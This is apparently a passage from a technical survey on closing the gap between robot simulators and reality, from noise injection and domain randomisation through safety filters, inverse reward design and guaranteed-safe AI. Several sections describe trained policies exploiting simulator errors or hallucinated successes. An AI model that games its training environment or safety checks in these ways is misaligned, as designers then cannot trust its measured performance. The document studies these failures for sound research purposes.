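Training on uncorrected video still improved every policy in the table, so hallucinated success reduced the benefit of training but did not eliminate it. Some of the gains from correction were measured in few trials. With correction, HaWMPO succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts instead of 29, and WoVR+ in 15 of 20 instead of 11, so chance could explain either gain. The evidence for WoVR on the Franka arm is stronger, with 72 successes in 90 attempts instead of 58.

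### Learned video against a hand-written simulator

A world model trained on real recordings can still be a better training environment than a hand-written simulator. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the two by testing policies on a real WidowX arm. One policy trained in generated video, with GPT-4o classifying each attempt as a success or failure. The other trained in SIMPLER, a simulator built to match this robot. Both started from the same policy, which had learned by copying demonstrations. The arm then attempted each task about 50 times.

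| Task | Starting policy | Trained in SIMPLER | Trained in the world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant into the blue sink | 4% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant into the yellow basket | 8% | 40% | 78% |

The policy trained in the world model did better on three of the four tasks, even though only the SIMPLER policy had practised on digital copies of the test scenes. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the physics, because the rewards also differed. Sharma and colleagues gave partial credit in SIMPLER, where few early attempts succeeded, while GPT-4o scored attempts in the world model as either 1 or 0. They also say it is unclear whether video models have more realistic physics than ordinary simulators. A video model does not compute overlaps between objects, so it cannot produce contact artefacts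 in the way PhysX did, but it can make an object disappear.

GPT-4o can also produce false successes, since it can misjudge an accurate video as well as accept a hallucinated one. Sharma and colleagues warn that such errors can mislead training, and that policies could exploit hallucinated physics. When they trained the policy to copy the imagined attempts that GPT-4o judged successful, instead of using reinforcement learning, it put the eggplant in the sink only 10 per cent of the time and got slightly worse with the drawer. They suggest that such copying may be more vulnerable to hallucinations and wrong verdicts.

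New recordings can make a video model more accurate. Sharma and colleagues collected about 100 real attempts at each task and trained the model further on them. When they replayed the same commands for opening the drawer, the updated model's video matched the real robot more closely than the old model's video or SIMPLER did. After more practice in the updated model, the policy closed the drawer 95 per cent of the time, up from 62 per cent. They also had the policy practise from a single image of the test scene, with no new recordings. This raised the success rate for closing the drawer to 100 per cent, but performance on the other tasks generally fell.

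Practising in a world model can also make better use of a limited number of real attempts. In the LIBERO tests, Jiang and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning the same 2,500 attempts that WoVR used, and it reached 44.6 per cent, compared with WoVR's 69.5. The advantage disappears when attempts are plentiful. On two simulated tasks, Zhou and colleagues let ordinary reinforcement learning run in the test environment until it stopped improving. From fixed starting positions it reached 95 and 99 per cent, compared with 93 and 92 for the policy that had practised in WoVR+'s generated video.

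## Closing the gap between simulation and reality

Designers who train a policy in a hand-written simulator can try to narrow the reality gap by making the simulator more accurate, or by changing the training so that the policy depends less on the simulator's errors. Researchers measure the gap in several ways. Some run the same policy in simulation and on the physical machine and compare the scores. Others send the same motor commands to both and measure how far the movements drift apart. Kadian and colleagues counted how many pairs of navigation policies their simulator ranked in the wrong order.

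A policy can have a small gap between simulation and reality and still perform poorly. In *Physically Grounded Data Generation for Robust Bimanual Policy Learning*, Dai, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained two policies to flip a cardboard box with a pair of robot arms. The better one succeeded in 93 per cent of simulated attempts and 82 per cent of real ones, a drop of 11 percentage points. The other dropped by only 3 points, from 38 to 35 per cent.

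### Matching the noise

In the early 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought programs developed on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones, partly because real sensors give unreliable readings. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, tested whether the right amount of simulated noise could prevent this. They used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across with eight infrared sensors. They measured its sensor readings and wheel speeds, fitted the simulator's equations to them, and recorded how much the real values fluctuated. Then they evolved neural-network controllers in simulation with no noise, noise of the measured size, and noise twice as large.

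In one task the robot had to drive around a 50 cm arena without hitting four cardboard cylinders, and in the other it had to drive towards a desk lamp. Jakobi and colleagues ran the evolution five times for each task and noise level, and loaded the resulting controllers onto the real robot. They marked each controller out of ten for how well it behaved in simulation and again for how closely the real robot matched that behaviour.

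| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Twice as large | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

One controller that evolved in a simulation without noise turned exactly 90 degrees each time and circled the arena indefinitely. It was blind on one side, which did not matter while every turn was exact. The real robot's turns varied in angle, so it left the circuit and hit objects on its blind side.

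Too much simulated noise allowed a different exploit. One lamp-seeking controller used two light sensors, each driving the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors caught little light. The network received brightness in coarse steps, and both readings fell into the lowest step, which produced no forward motion. In simulation, the doubled noise occasionally lifted both readings into a higher step, and the robot advanced. The real robot had too little noise for this, so it jittered from side to side, crept towards the lamp and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

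The marks are weak evidence for a precise optimal noise level. Jakobi and colleagues awarded them by eye, and the results overlap between groups of five controllers each. Ha and Schmidhuber later found a similar pattern in their learned version of Doom, where adding some randomness helped but adding too much hurt. The two faulty controllers are more informative than the averages because they show how a search can exploit too much noise as well as too little.

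Simulated noise can match the size of real sensor noise but miss correlations between sensors. Jakobi and colleagues gave each sensor its own random error, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that errors are correlated within some groups of real sensors. Averaging eight sensors reduces noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, if their errors are independent, but not if all eight share the same error. A controller that evolved with independent noise could therefore rely on an average that is much noisier on the real robot. Meeden found that controllers transferred better when the simulator included shared errors.

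### Testing every circuit on several chips

A circuit evolved on real hardware can also depend too much on its test conditions, as Adrian Thompson's tone detector did. Thompson proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips of the same type. The chips would come from different batches so that they differed as much as possible. Heat pumps would hold them at different temperatures, and their supply voltages would vary across the permitted range. A circuit would need to work on all of them to score well. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer than with one chip.

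Ten chips cannot cover every combination of conditions, because five temperatures and three voltages already make 150 combinations of chip, temperature and voltage. Thompson hoped that evolution would produce one general circuit more easily than a circuit with a special trick for each test.

Adrian Thompson later built a controlled test environment called the Evolvatron, which he described in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). Whitley and colleagues cite that work as concluding that the conditions during evolution strongly affect whether the finished circuit keeps working.

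Their own search used only one chip, and the oscillator it evolved did not work the same way on others of the same model. Of the three they tried, two gave no output, and the third produced a stronger signal at a completely different frequency. By comparison, the frequency of their hand-designed oscillator had varied by only about 6 per cent between chips. The evolved circuit was also sensitive to temperature. When they heated its original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output died. When they cooled the chip to 7 °C, it produced nothing for several minutes, until it had warmed up again.

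These differences also kept Whitley and colleagues from speeding up their search by dividing the candidates among several chips, since a circuit's score would depend on which chip it ran on. Thompson's plan avoids this problem by running every candidate on every chip, but its ten chips together can test only as many candidates as one chip could in the same time.

### Measuring the real machine

System identification means fitting a simulator's parameters to real-world measurements. Lupu and colleagues did this by pressing their robot's leg onto a kitchen scale to find the stiffness of its joints. Jiang and Tan (2021), in *Learning an Accurate Physics Simulator via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a soft floor, whose stiffness an engineer can find by measuring how far it sinks under different pressures.

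The measurements may fit more than one description of the physics. Suppose an engineer turns a joint at 1 radian per second and measures a resistance of 2 N·m. A constant friction of 2 N·m fits this result, but so does a friction of 1 N·m plus 1 N·m for each radian per second of speed. At 10 radians per second, the constant model predicts 2 N·m and the other predicts 11 N·m. If the engineer wrongly chooses the constant model, fast movements take far too little effort in simulation, and a search that rewards speed will favour them. The engineer needs measurements at the speeds the search will reach, but those speeds may be hard to predict.

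Motors are particularly hard to describe with a few constants because the torque at a joint can depend on springs, friction and delays in the electronics. In 2019, Jemin Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the motor model in their simulator of the four-legged robot ANYmal with a small neural network. They recorded a few minutes of real joint movement and trained the network to predict a joint's torque from its recent position errors and speeds. The simulator used ordinary equations of motion for the rest of the body. Policies trained in this combined simulator worked on the real robot without further training.

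A network that models one joint has much less to learn than a world model of the whole robot. Its inputs are a few recent numbers, so a short recording can cover most of the combinations that occur in normal use. The network can still be wrong for movements faster than any in the recording.

Jiang and Tan extended this approach to contact with the ground. Their simulator, SimGAN, also keeps the equations of motion, but a neural network adjusts the friction, bounce and motor strength according to what the robot is doing. Motors can become weaker at high speed, for example, and the floor can push back harder as a foot sinks in. The method has four steps:

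1. The robot records less than ten minutes of movement in the target environment.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish recorded movements from simulated ones.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameter network until the discriminator finds it hard to tell the two apart.
4. Reinforcement learning then improves the robot's policy in the adjusted simulator.

Jiang and Tan keep the simulator's equations so that it obeys basic laws such as the conservation of energy, but this depends on the learned values staying within physical limits. If a network set a foot's coefficient of restitution above 1, the foot would leave the floor faster than it arrived.

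SimGAN outperformed both domain randomisation and further training in the target environment. However, the researchers had little access to robots in 2020, so they used a second simulator in place of the real world, with changes such as a soft floor or a heavier leg. The test showed that SimGAN could recover differences programmed into a simulator. A real robot may also differ from the original simulator in ways that no setting of friction, bounce or motor strength can reproduce.

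### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation accepts that some parameters will remain uncertain. The designer chooses a range for each one, and the computer draws new values for every simulated trial. If ξ stands for one set of values, p for the distribution they come from and J_ξ(π) for the value of policy π in that simulator, training looks for the policy that maximises

E_{ξ∼p}[J_ξ(π)],

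the average value over all the simulators.

The cart that has to stop at a wall after 10 metres is an example. It brakes at a fixed rate, starting as late as possible, and crashes if the floor has too little grip for that rate. Half the simulators have the dry floor, which allows braking at up to 7.85 m/s², and half have the wet floor, which allows up to 5 m/s².

| Braking rate | Time | Dry floor | Wet floor |
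|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 m/s² | 2.75 s | Stops | Crashes |
| 5 m/s² | 3.00 s | Stops | Stops |

A search that used only the dry floor would choose the faster plan. If a crash adds a ten-second penalty, that plan averages 2.75 + ½ × 10 = 7.75 seconds across both floors. The slower plan averages 3.00 seconds, so randomisation leads the search to a plan that is safe on either floor.

The average also depends on how often each floor occurs. If only 2 per cent of the simulators have a wet floor, the fast plan averages 2.75 + 0.02 × 10 = 2.95 seconds, including the crash penalty. It again has the lowest average, although it crashes every time the floor is wet. A designer who wants the cart to be safe on rare floors has to simulate them more often than they occur in reality or increase the crash penalty.

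Now suppose the real brakes respond a tenth of a second late and the simulator has no parameter for this delay. With the slower plan, the cart reaches 6.7 m/s and rolls another 67 cm before it starts to brake. It hits the wall at 2.6 m/s on both the wet and the dry floor. However many friction values the designer added, the brakes would still respond instantly in every simulator, so the search would not favor plans that brake earlier.

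A wide range for one parameter can sometimes compensate for the omission of another. Suppose the designer includes floors that allow only 4 m/s², and the cart can brake harder when it detects that it is late. It now starts braking after 5 metres, at 6.3 m/s. With the delay, it needs to brake at 4.6 m/s² to stop in time, which the wet floor allows. The extra caution raises the planned time to 3.16 seconds on every floor. It would not be enough for a delay of 0.2 seconds, which would require braking at 5.4 m/s² and cause the cart to crash on the wet floor.

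Jakobi and colleagues tested a similar idea by doubling the noise in their simulator. They hoped that a controller able to cope with the extra uncertainty would also cope with the simulator's errors, but they called the evidence inconclusive.

### Soft boxes and misplaced fingers

When Dai and colleagues moved their box-flipping policies to real robots, they ran into an effect that their simulation had no parameter for. They had varied a single human demonstration in simulation, kept attempts that drifted off course but still succeeded, and trained a policy to copy them. They also varied the box's mass from 0.5 to 3 kg and its friction coefficient from 0.8 to 1.2. In 40 real attempts at each of four tasks, the most common failure was still the object slipping.

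Dai and colleagues think the main reason was that real cardboard deforms under pressure, while the simulated box stays rigid. The cardboard's surface compresses and its edges become rounder, which reduces the effective friction and changes the direction in which the surface pushes back.

With a friction coefficient of 0.8, a hand can push a cardboard box at up to 38.7 degrees from the perpendicular before it slips, because the tangent of 38.7° is 0.8. If the cardboard dents so that its surface tilts by 10 degrees, the limit on one side falls to 28.7 degrees. For a push from that side, the box behaves as if its friction coefficient were 0.55, well below the range used in training. Training with a wider range of friction might have prepared the policy for some of these slips. But the tilt also makes slipping harder in the opposite direction, and a single friction coefficient cannot reproduce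 both effects.

The better policy did well despite this because it had practised recovering from mistakes. Some flips lasted less than half a second, which left little time to correct a bad contact, so examples of useful corrections were especially valuable.

Robot hands can have more trouble moving from simulation to reality. In *ReDex*, Li, Tabatabaee and colleagues (2026) trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to flip an object over and grip it again. They randomised the object's physical properties, the controller settings and the noise. On the real hand, the policy succeeded in 7 of 50 attempts with a block and a phone. It usually coordinated the fingers well, but often released the object at the wrong moment.

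The researchers repaired the policy on the hardware instead of returning to the simulator. An operator could loosen a single finger and push it into place while the policy kept controlling the others. The researchers then trained a new policy to copy 30 corrected attempts for each object, and it succeeded in 43 of 50 attempts. For the block, the operator guided the hand for only 2.4 minutes in total.

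Unlike the original, the new policy also had the advantage of information about the forces at its fingertips. In a smaller test with the block, a policy that learned only from the corrected movements succeeded 4 times out of 10, compared with 9 for the full method. Li and colleagues also trained a separate policy for each object, and warn that these policies may generalise less well than the original.

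An old remedy is to finish training on the real machine. Jakobi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which controllers for the same Khepera robot transferred badly from a simulator. The controllers worked reliably after a few more generations of evolution on the real robot.

### Staying where the simulator is accurate

If designers know where a simulator is wrong, they can train the policy to avoid those situations. This resembles the penalties for uncertainty in learned models, except that the designers choose which situations to avoid instead of relying on disagreement between networks to identify them.

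In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a policy in simulation to control a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that holds extremely hot plasma in a magnetic field. The policy controlled 19 magnetic coils and updated its commands 10,000 times a second. The simulator described some states of the plasma poorly, so the team used penalties and ended simulated trials early to keep the policy out of those states. They also varied the uncertain properties of the plasma from one trial to the next. The policy then controlled plasma in the real machine without further training.

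This method only covers errors that somebody already knows about. The physicists who worked with Punch could have ended every search that placed two atoms at the same point in space if they had thought of that error beforehand.

Kim, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *ConCent*, use a real demonstration to decide which simulated contacts to trust. Their robot had to put a 40 mm block into a 42 mm square hole, where a slight error makes the block catch on the edge and turn in the gripper. Their method works as follows:

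1. A camera that measures depth records one successful demonstration, and software tracks points on the objects.
2. The simulator represents the surfaces of the objects with small spheres. A search repeats the demonstrated commands in simulation and shifts the spheres near each contact until the simulated objects move more like the real ones.
3. Another replay produces a list of the parts that touched at each stage, as the gripper picked up the block, lined it up with the hole and pushed it in.
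4. Reinforcement learning rewards the policy for bringing the same parts together in the same order.

At each stage, the main part of the reward is exp(−d/σ), where d is the largest distance between any two parts that should be touching and σ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. Because only the largest distance counts, the policy cannot earn a high reward by making one contact and ignoring the others.

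The final policy used camera images as input. Kim and colleagues tested it in 20 real attempts and compared it with versions that used the original spheres, a hand-written reward for the block's position, or both. All the versions picked up and aligned the block the same way and differed only in how they inserted it.

| | Reward for demonstrated contacts | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected spheres | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
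| Original spheres | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

Rewarding the demonstrated contacts did not help when the simulated surfaces were wrong. It probably did help once they were corrected, although with only 20 attempts, the difference between 10 and 16 could be due to chance. The correction itself made a large difference, more than the average error in the block's position suggests. During a replay of the insertion, that error fell only from 13.1 to 9.1 mm, which is still much larger than the spare room in the hole, but the simulated block entered the hole instead of slipping against the rim.

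To save computing time, Kim and colleagues simulated physical collisions only for the 78 of 512 spheres that had touched something in the demonstration. The other spheres exert no force. Instead, the policy receives a penalty when it brings them too close to another object, and the trial ends if they overlap badly. The method steers the policy towards the contacts that one person used, so the policy is unlikely to find a better way of inserting the block. Kim and colleagues have tested the method only on rigid objects, and spheres that keep a fixed shape would not reproduce the soft cardboard that caused problems for Dai and colleagues.

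### Whether realism can impede learning

Some roboticists think the effort to make simulators realistic has gone too far. Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, based on their work on Apollo, a humanoid robot built by Apptronik. They accept that a policy needs a realistic simulator before it can run on hardware, but object to using that simulator for all of its training.

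Measurements fitted to one simulator may not suit another, because the two can calculate friction or contact differently. This makes it hard for a team that has put a lot of work into one simulator to try another.

Morgenstein and colleagues also complain that realistic physics can make a large robot harder to train. A typical controller pulls each joint towards a target angle like a spring, with a stiffness called the gain. Reinforcement learning explores by adding random offsets to the targets. They estimate that the necessary gain grows in proportion to the robot's mass times its height. If every dimension grows by a factor of c, mass grows by c³, so the gain must grow by c⁴, but the motors' maximum torque grows by only about c³.

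A robot twice as large therefore needs 16 times the gain but has only 8 times the torque. If an offset of 0.1 radians uses 30 per cent of the small robot's available torque, it uses 60 per cent of the large robot's, and an offset of 0.2 radians requires more than its motors can supply. Many random offsets then push the motors to their limits, which makes exploration inefficient. Lower gains make learning easier, but the resulting policy works badly on the real robot.

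Morgenstein and colleagues train in two simulators. The first has low gains and leaves out joint friction, delays, and limits on torque and speed. While a policy learns to walk there, a separate network learns to predict the next pose of the robot, Apollo. A second policy then trains in a simulator that the team has checked carefully against the real robot. It earns reward for following the predicted poses, but must find motor commands that work under the more realistic physics. This second policy runs on the robot.

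The first simulator leaves out limits that have mattered on other machines. Kang and colleagues' one-legged robot completed a flip in simulation only when the simulator ignored how motors weaken at high speed. In the two-stage method, a movement like that would fail in the second simulator, and the new policy would have to change or drop it. An exploit that also works in the second simulator is more likely to reach the real robot, so the method still depends on that simulator's accuracy.

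Morgenstein and colleagues do not report success rates for their method or compare it with training only in the realistic simulator. Their argument about gains is a plausible reason to start with simpler physics, particularly for heavy robots, but it does not show that a policy can do without realistic physics later. Kim and colleagues raised the number of successful insertions from 4 to 16 out of 20 by correcting the surfaces around one hole, while leaving most of the simulated scene unchanged.

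## Safety constraints and proofs that depend on a physical model

Designers can restrict what the agent may do instead of making the simulator more accurate. They can limit how often it causes harm or override its dangerous commands, and some researchers want a mathematical proof of safety before an advanced AI system runs at all. These safeguards also depend on a description of the physical world, and they can fail where that description is wrong.

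### A limit on harm

Constrained reinforcement learning scores harm separately from reward. At each step the agent receives a reward and a cost, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ c,

where J_R is the expected total reward, J_C is the expected total cost and c is the limit. A common method maximises J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − c), raising λ while the cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. This λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and it acts as a penalty whose size the training finds by itself.

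With 2 per cent of floors wet and a ten-second crash penalty, the fast plan was still the best one for the braking cart, although it crashes on every wet floor. If the designer instead limits crashes to 1 per cent of runs, the fast plan breaks the limit because it crashes in 2 per cent. The best permitted policy then picks the fast or slow plan at random with equal probability, averaging 2.875 seconds and crashing in exactly 1 per cent of runs. The multiplier on the crash limit is 12.5 seconds per crash, the penalty at which the two plans tie.

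The limit applies to simulated crashes. If the simulator lets the cart brake at 50 m/s², the plan that brakes 74 cm from the wall causes no simulated crash, so even a limit of zero crashes permits it.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, point out that designers have to write the cost functions as well as the reward, and can make mistakes in both. They search for conditions in which a trained policy breaks a written safety rule, such as a limit on how far a simulated lunar lander may tilt when it is less than 5 metres above the ground. They then retrain the policy around the first unsafe action in each failure. The search can uncover failures too rare to have much effect on the average reward, such as crashes that happen only on wet floors. But it varies only the uncertain parameters that the designer has listed, within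 chosen bounds, so it will not find crashes caused by brake delay if brake delay isn't on the list.

### Filters that override commands

A safety filter sits between the agent and the motors and changes a command only when it would lead to danger. The designer describes the machine by an equation of motion, ẋ = f(x) + B(x)u, where x is the state, ẋ is its rate of change and u is the command. The designer also chooses a function h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter then replaces the agent's command with the nearest available command that satisfies

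∇h(x) · (f(x) + B(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

The left side is the rate at which h changes. Well inside the safe region h can fall quickly, but at the edge, where h = 0, it cannot fall. The constant α sets how quickly the machine may approach the edge. If every state has an available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function. A machine that starts in the safe region then stays there, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) sets out. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind.

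For the cart, let d be the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the hardest braking that the designer believes possible. The cart can stop in time if v² is at most 2bd, so the designer can use h = 2bd − v². The distance shrinks at rate v and the commanded acceleration u changes the speed, so h changes at the rate −2bv − 2vu. Putting this into the condition gives

u ≤ α(2bd − v²)/(2v) − b.

The filter requires full braking at the edge of the safe region. The table is calculated with a very large α, which lets the cart accelerate until it reaches the edge.

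| Value of b in the filter | Braking starts at | Dry floor (7.85 m/s²) | Wet floor (5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s² | 9.26 m | Hits the wall at 7.9 m/s | Hits the wall at 8.2 m/s |
| 7.85 m/s² | 6.62 m | Stops | Hits the wall at 4.4 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 5.56 m | Stops | Stops |

A smaller α makes the filter act earlier. With b = 7.85 and α = 10 per second, it begins to reduce the thrust after 5.9 metres. The mathematics is correct in every row of the table, but the first row assumes that the cart's tyres never slip.

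A designer might know the grip limit and still choose a bad h. Suppose the filter uses h with b = 50, but its list of available commands correctly stops at 7.85 m/s² of braking. Near the wall, the filter requires more braking than the list contains, so its calculation has no solution and h is not a valid barrier function for this cart. If nobody checks beforehand, the conflict appears only when the cart is already too close to stop. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance where a filter will always have a solution for machines with linear equations of motion. The method takes the equations and the actuator limits as given.

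*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) notes that the standard definition also leaves out disturbances. If the warehouse floor slopes towards the wall by up to 5 per cent, gravity reduces braking by up to 0.49 m/s², and the designer should lower b from 7.85 to about 7.36. This protects the cart on any slope up to 5 per cent, but someone has to know the floor's maximum slope.

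### Controllers with proofs of stability

Control engineers argued publicly about proofs of this kind in the 1980s. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while the machine runs, so the engineer need not know all the machine's parameters in advance. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. The proofs assumed that the engineer knew the machine's relative degree, which in simple cases is the number of successive lags between a command and the response. Real machines have extra fast lags, for example because a shaft twists slightly before it turns its load, and engineers usually leave these out of their models to keep the controller simple.

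Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, simulated one of these controllers on a machine that had such lags. In the notation of control engineering, its response was

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229).

The controller's design allowed only for the first factor, which describes a machine that takes about a second to respond and whose output settles at twice the size of a steady command. The second factor responds about 15 times faster and leaves steady commands unchanged, so slow tests would hardly reveal it.

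The controller sent the machine the command u = k_y y + k_r r, where y is the measured output and r is the signal the output should follow. It compared y with the output of an ideal model and adjusted the two gains, k_y and k_r, according to the error. Rohrs and colleagues then used the signal

r(t) = 0.3 + 1.85 sin(16.1t).

At about 2.6 cycles per second, the machine's output lags by half a cycle, so corrections push in the wrong direction. The oscillation and the gains grew steadily, and the system became unstable within 20 simulated seconds. With a slower signal, 0.3 + 2.0 sin(8t), the lag was smaller and the system stayed stable.

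A disturbance could cause instability more slowly. With r fixed at 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin(8t) added to the output, the output seemed to settle, but k_y kept drifting until the system failed. This can happen because, when r is constant, the output settles at r whenever k_y + k_r = 0.5. Many pairs of gains meet this condition, such as −1 and 1.5 or −10 and 10.5, and a disturbance can push the gains from one pair toward another. Under the designer's equations, the machine is stable for any negative k_y, but with the fast lags included, it becomes unstable once k_y falls below about −17.

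According to Rohrs and colleagues, the time until failure is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Halving the disturbance therefore makes the failure take four times as long to appear, so a brief test might miss it.

The 1983 report concluded that these algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other control methods. In the journal version, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) allowed their use where engineers could guarantee stability in another way, for example by switching to a proven backup controller.

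The journal printed a reply by Karl Åström, a control theorist whose self-tuning regulator was one of the algorithms criticized. He thanked Rohrs for challenging "the adaptive establishment" and said he thought the main problem was the signal. A constant signal can determine only one gain, so if a controller adjusts two, they can drift. A slow oscillation determines both if it is large enough to outweigh the disturbances. When the signal is poor, the controller can add a small test signal or stop adapting. Åström summed this up as "don't fit a model to bad data".

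Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, lists the example among several failures that theorists later explained and remedied. One remedy keeps the gains within fixed bounds. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, proved that a version of this remedy copes with omitted dynamics when the machine is linear and sensors can measure its whole state. In the example, a bound of −10 on k_y would stop the drift well before −17, but an engineer would need some idea of the fast lags to choose that bound. Altın and Barton later found the same weakness in a related field, in adaptive controllers that improve by repeating the same task.

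### Rewards as evidence about intent

Costs, filters and bounds all require the designer to know what to restrict. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) address the case where the designer has forgotten something in *Inverse Reward Design*. Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, given the environment the designer had in mind. If two rewards would have led to the same behaviour in that environment, the robot considers both plausible, even though the designer wrote only one.

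In their model, the reward for a path is w·φ, where φ lists features of the path, such as how much of each terrain it crosses, and w gives a weight to each feature. The robot estimates the true weights using

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here w̃ is the weights that the designer wrote, and φ̃ lists the average feature values of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. P(w) is the robot's prior over the weights, and β is the designer's assumed skill at writing rewards. Z(w) corrects for how well other written rewards would have done. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava entry in φ̃ is zero, so the written reward gives the robot no information about the weight on lava.

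A robot that is uncertain about the reward for crossing lava may still cross it. Suppose a short path crosses one square of lava and loses 5 points for travel, while a detour loses 9. The robot considers reward weights of −10, 0 and +10 for lava equally likely. Their average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the short path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights. The short path then scores −15 and the detour −9, so the robot takes the detour.

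*Inverse Reward Design* tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map also had 5 per cent lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The designer's reward came from a formula fitted to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares. The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava in fewer runs than one that followed the written reward literally. Both did worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three known terrains, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

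Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a huge pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would help, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, then looks for a true reward that explains them all. A designer could write one reward for a dry warehouse and another for a wet ramp without having to find one formula that works in both.

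Inverse reward design helps with physical limits only if the robot's features include them. If a robot can measure motor temperature, and its motors stayed cool throughout training, it could avoid a hot motor as it avoids lava. But the method assumes the transition model is correct, so it would not protect a cart whose model allows braking at 50 m/s².

### Guaranteed safe AI

In a position paper, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of safety-critical AI should have to provide quantitative guarantees. They compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. Tests alone are not enough, in their view, because testers can miss serious failures and an adversary may be better at finding them.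 Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model predicts what the AI's outputs will do to the world.
- A safety specification states, in mathematical terms, which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

Their "world model" can be hand-written or learned. They rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded.

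| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions hidden in the training data and the program |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, compared with models made by people |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they correctly simplify the laws of physics |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

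The video models used to train robot policies would belong at level 1. Dalrymple and colleagues think level 4 is possible in principle, because present theories of physics are accurate enough for contemporary AI systems, but it would require immense computation. Even perfect laws of physics would not be enough without facts about the starting conditions. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells.

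A world model can also allow a range of behaviour instead of making one prediction. The cart's designer could specify that the floor allows braking of between 5 and 7.85 m/s² and require the verifier to check every value in that range. The fast plan would fail and the three-second plan would pass. But if the model leaves out a 0.1-second brake delay, the verifier approves a plan that hits the wall at 2.6 m/s.

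### The objection that physical models are incomplete

To the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, Dalrymple and colleagues first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, and a policy provably meets the specification over n steps in the model, the policy should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a robot that acts 50 times a second and an ε of 0.001, this gives 90 per cent over two seconds but only 37 per cent over 20. To reach 99 per cent over an hour, ε would have to be about one in 18 million. The calculation also needs a trustworthy value for ε. If the model omits a brake delay, the omission affects every run, but an estimate of ε based on tests without hard braking would not reflect it.

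Their second reply is that an AI can be dangerous on a large scale only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a plan needs accurate predictions only for the events along its own path, and the AI can correct its course as it goes, while a safety proof has to cover everything that could cause harm. People might also be unable to inspect the AI's own model.

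Their third and strongest reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. An auditor who reads "maximum braking 50 m/s²" can ask where the number came from, which is much harder when the assumption is implicit in a trained network. But an auditor cannot read an assumption that the designer never wrote down. Punch's physicists had an explicit, well-vetted energy model but did not notice that it allowed atoms to overlap.

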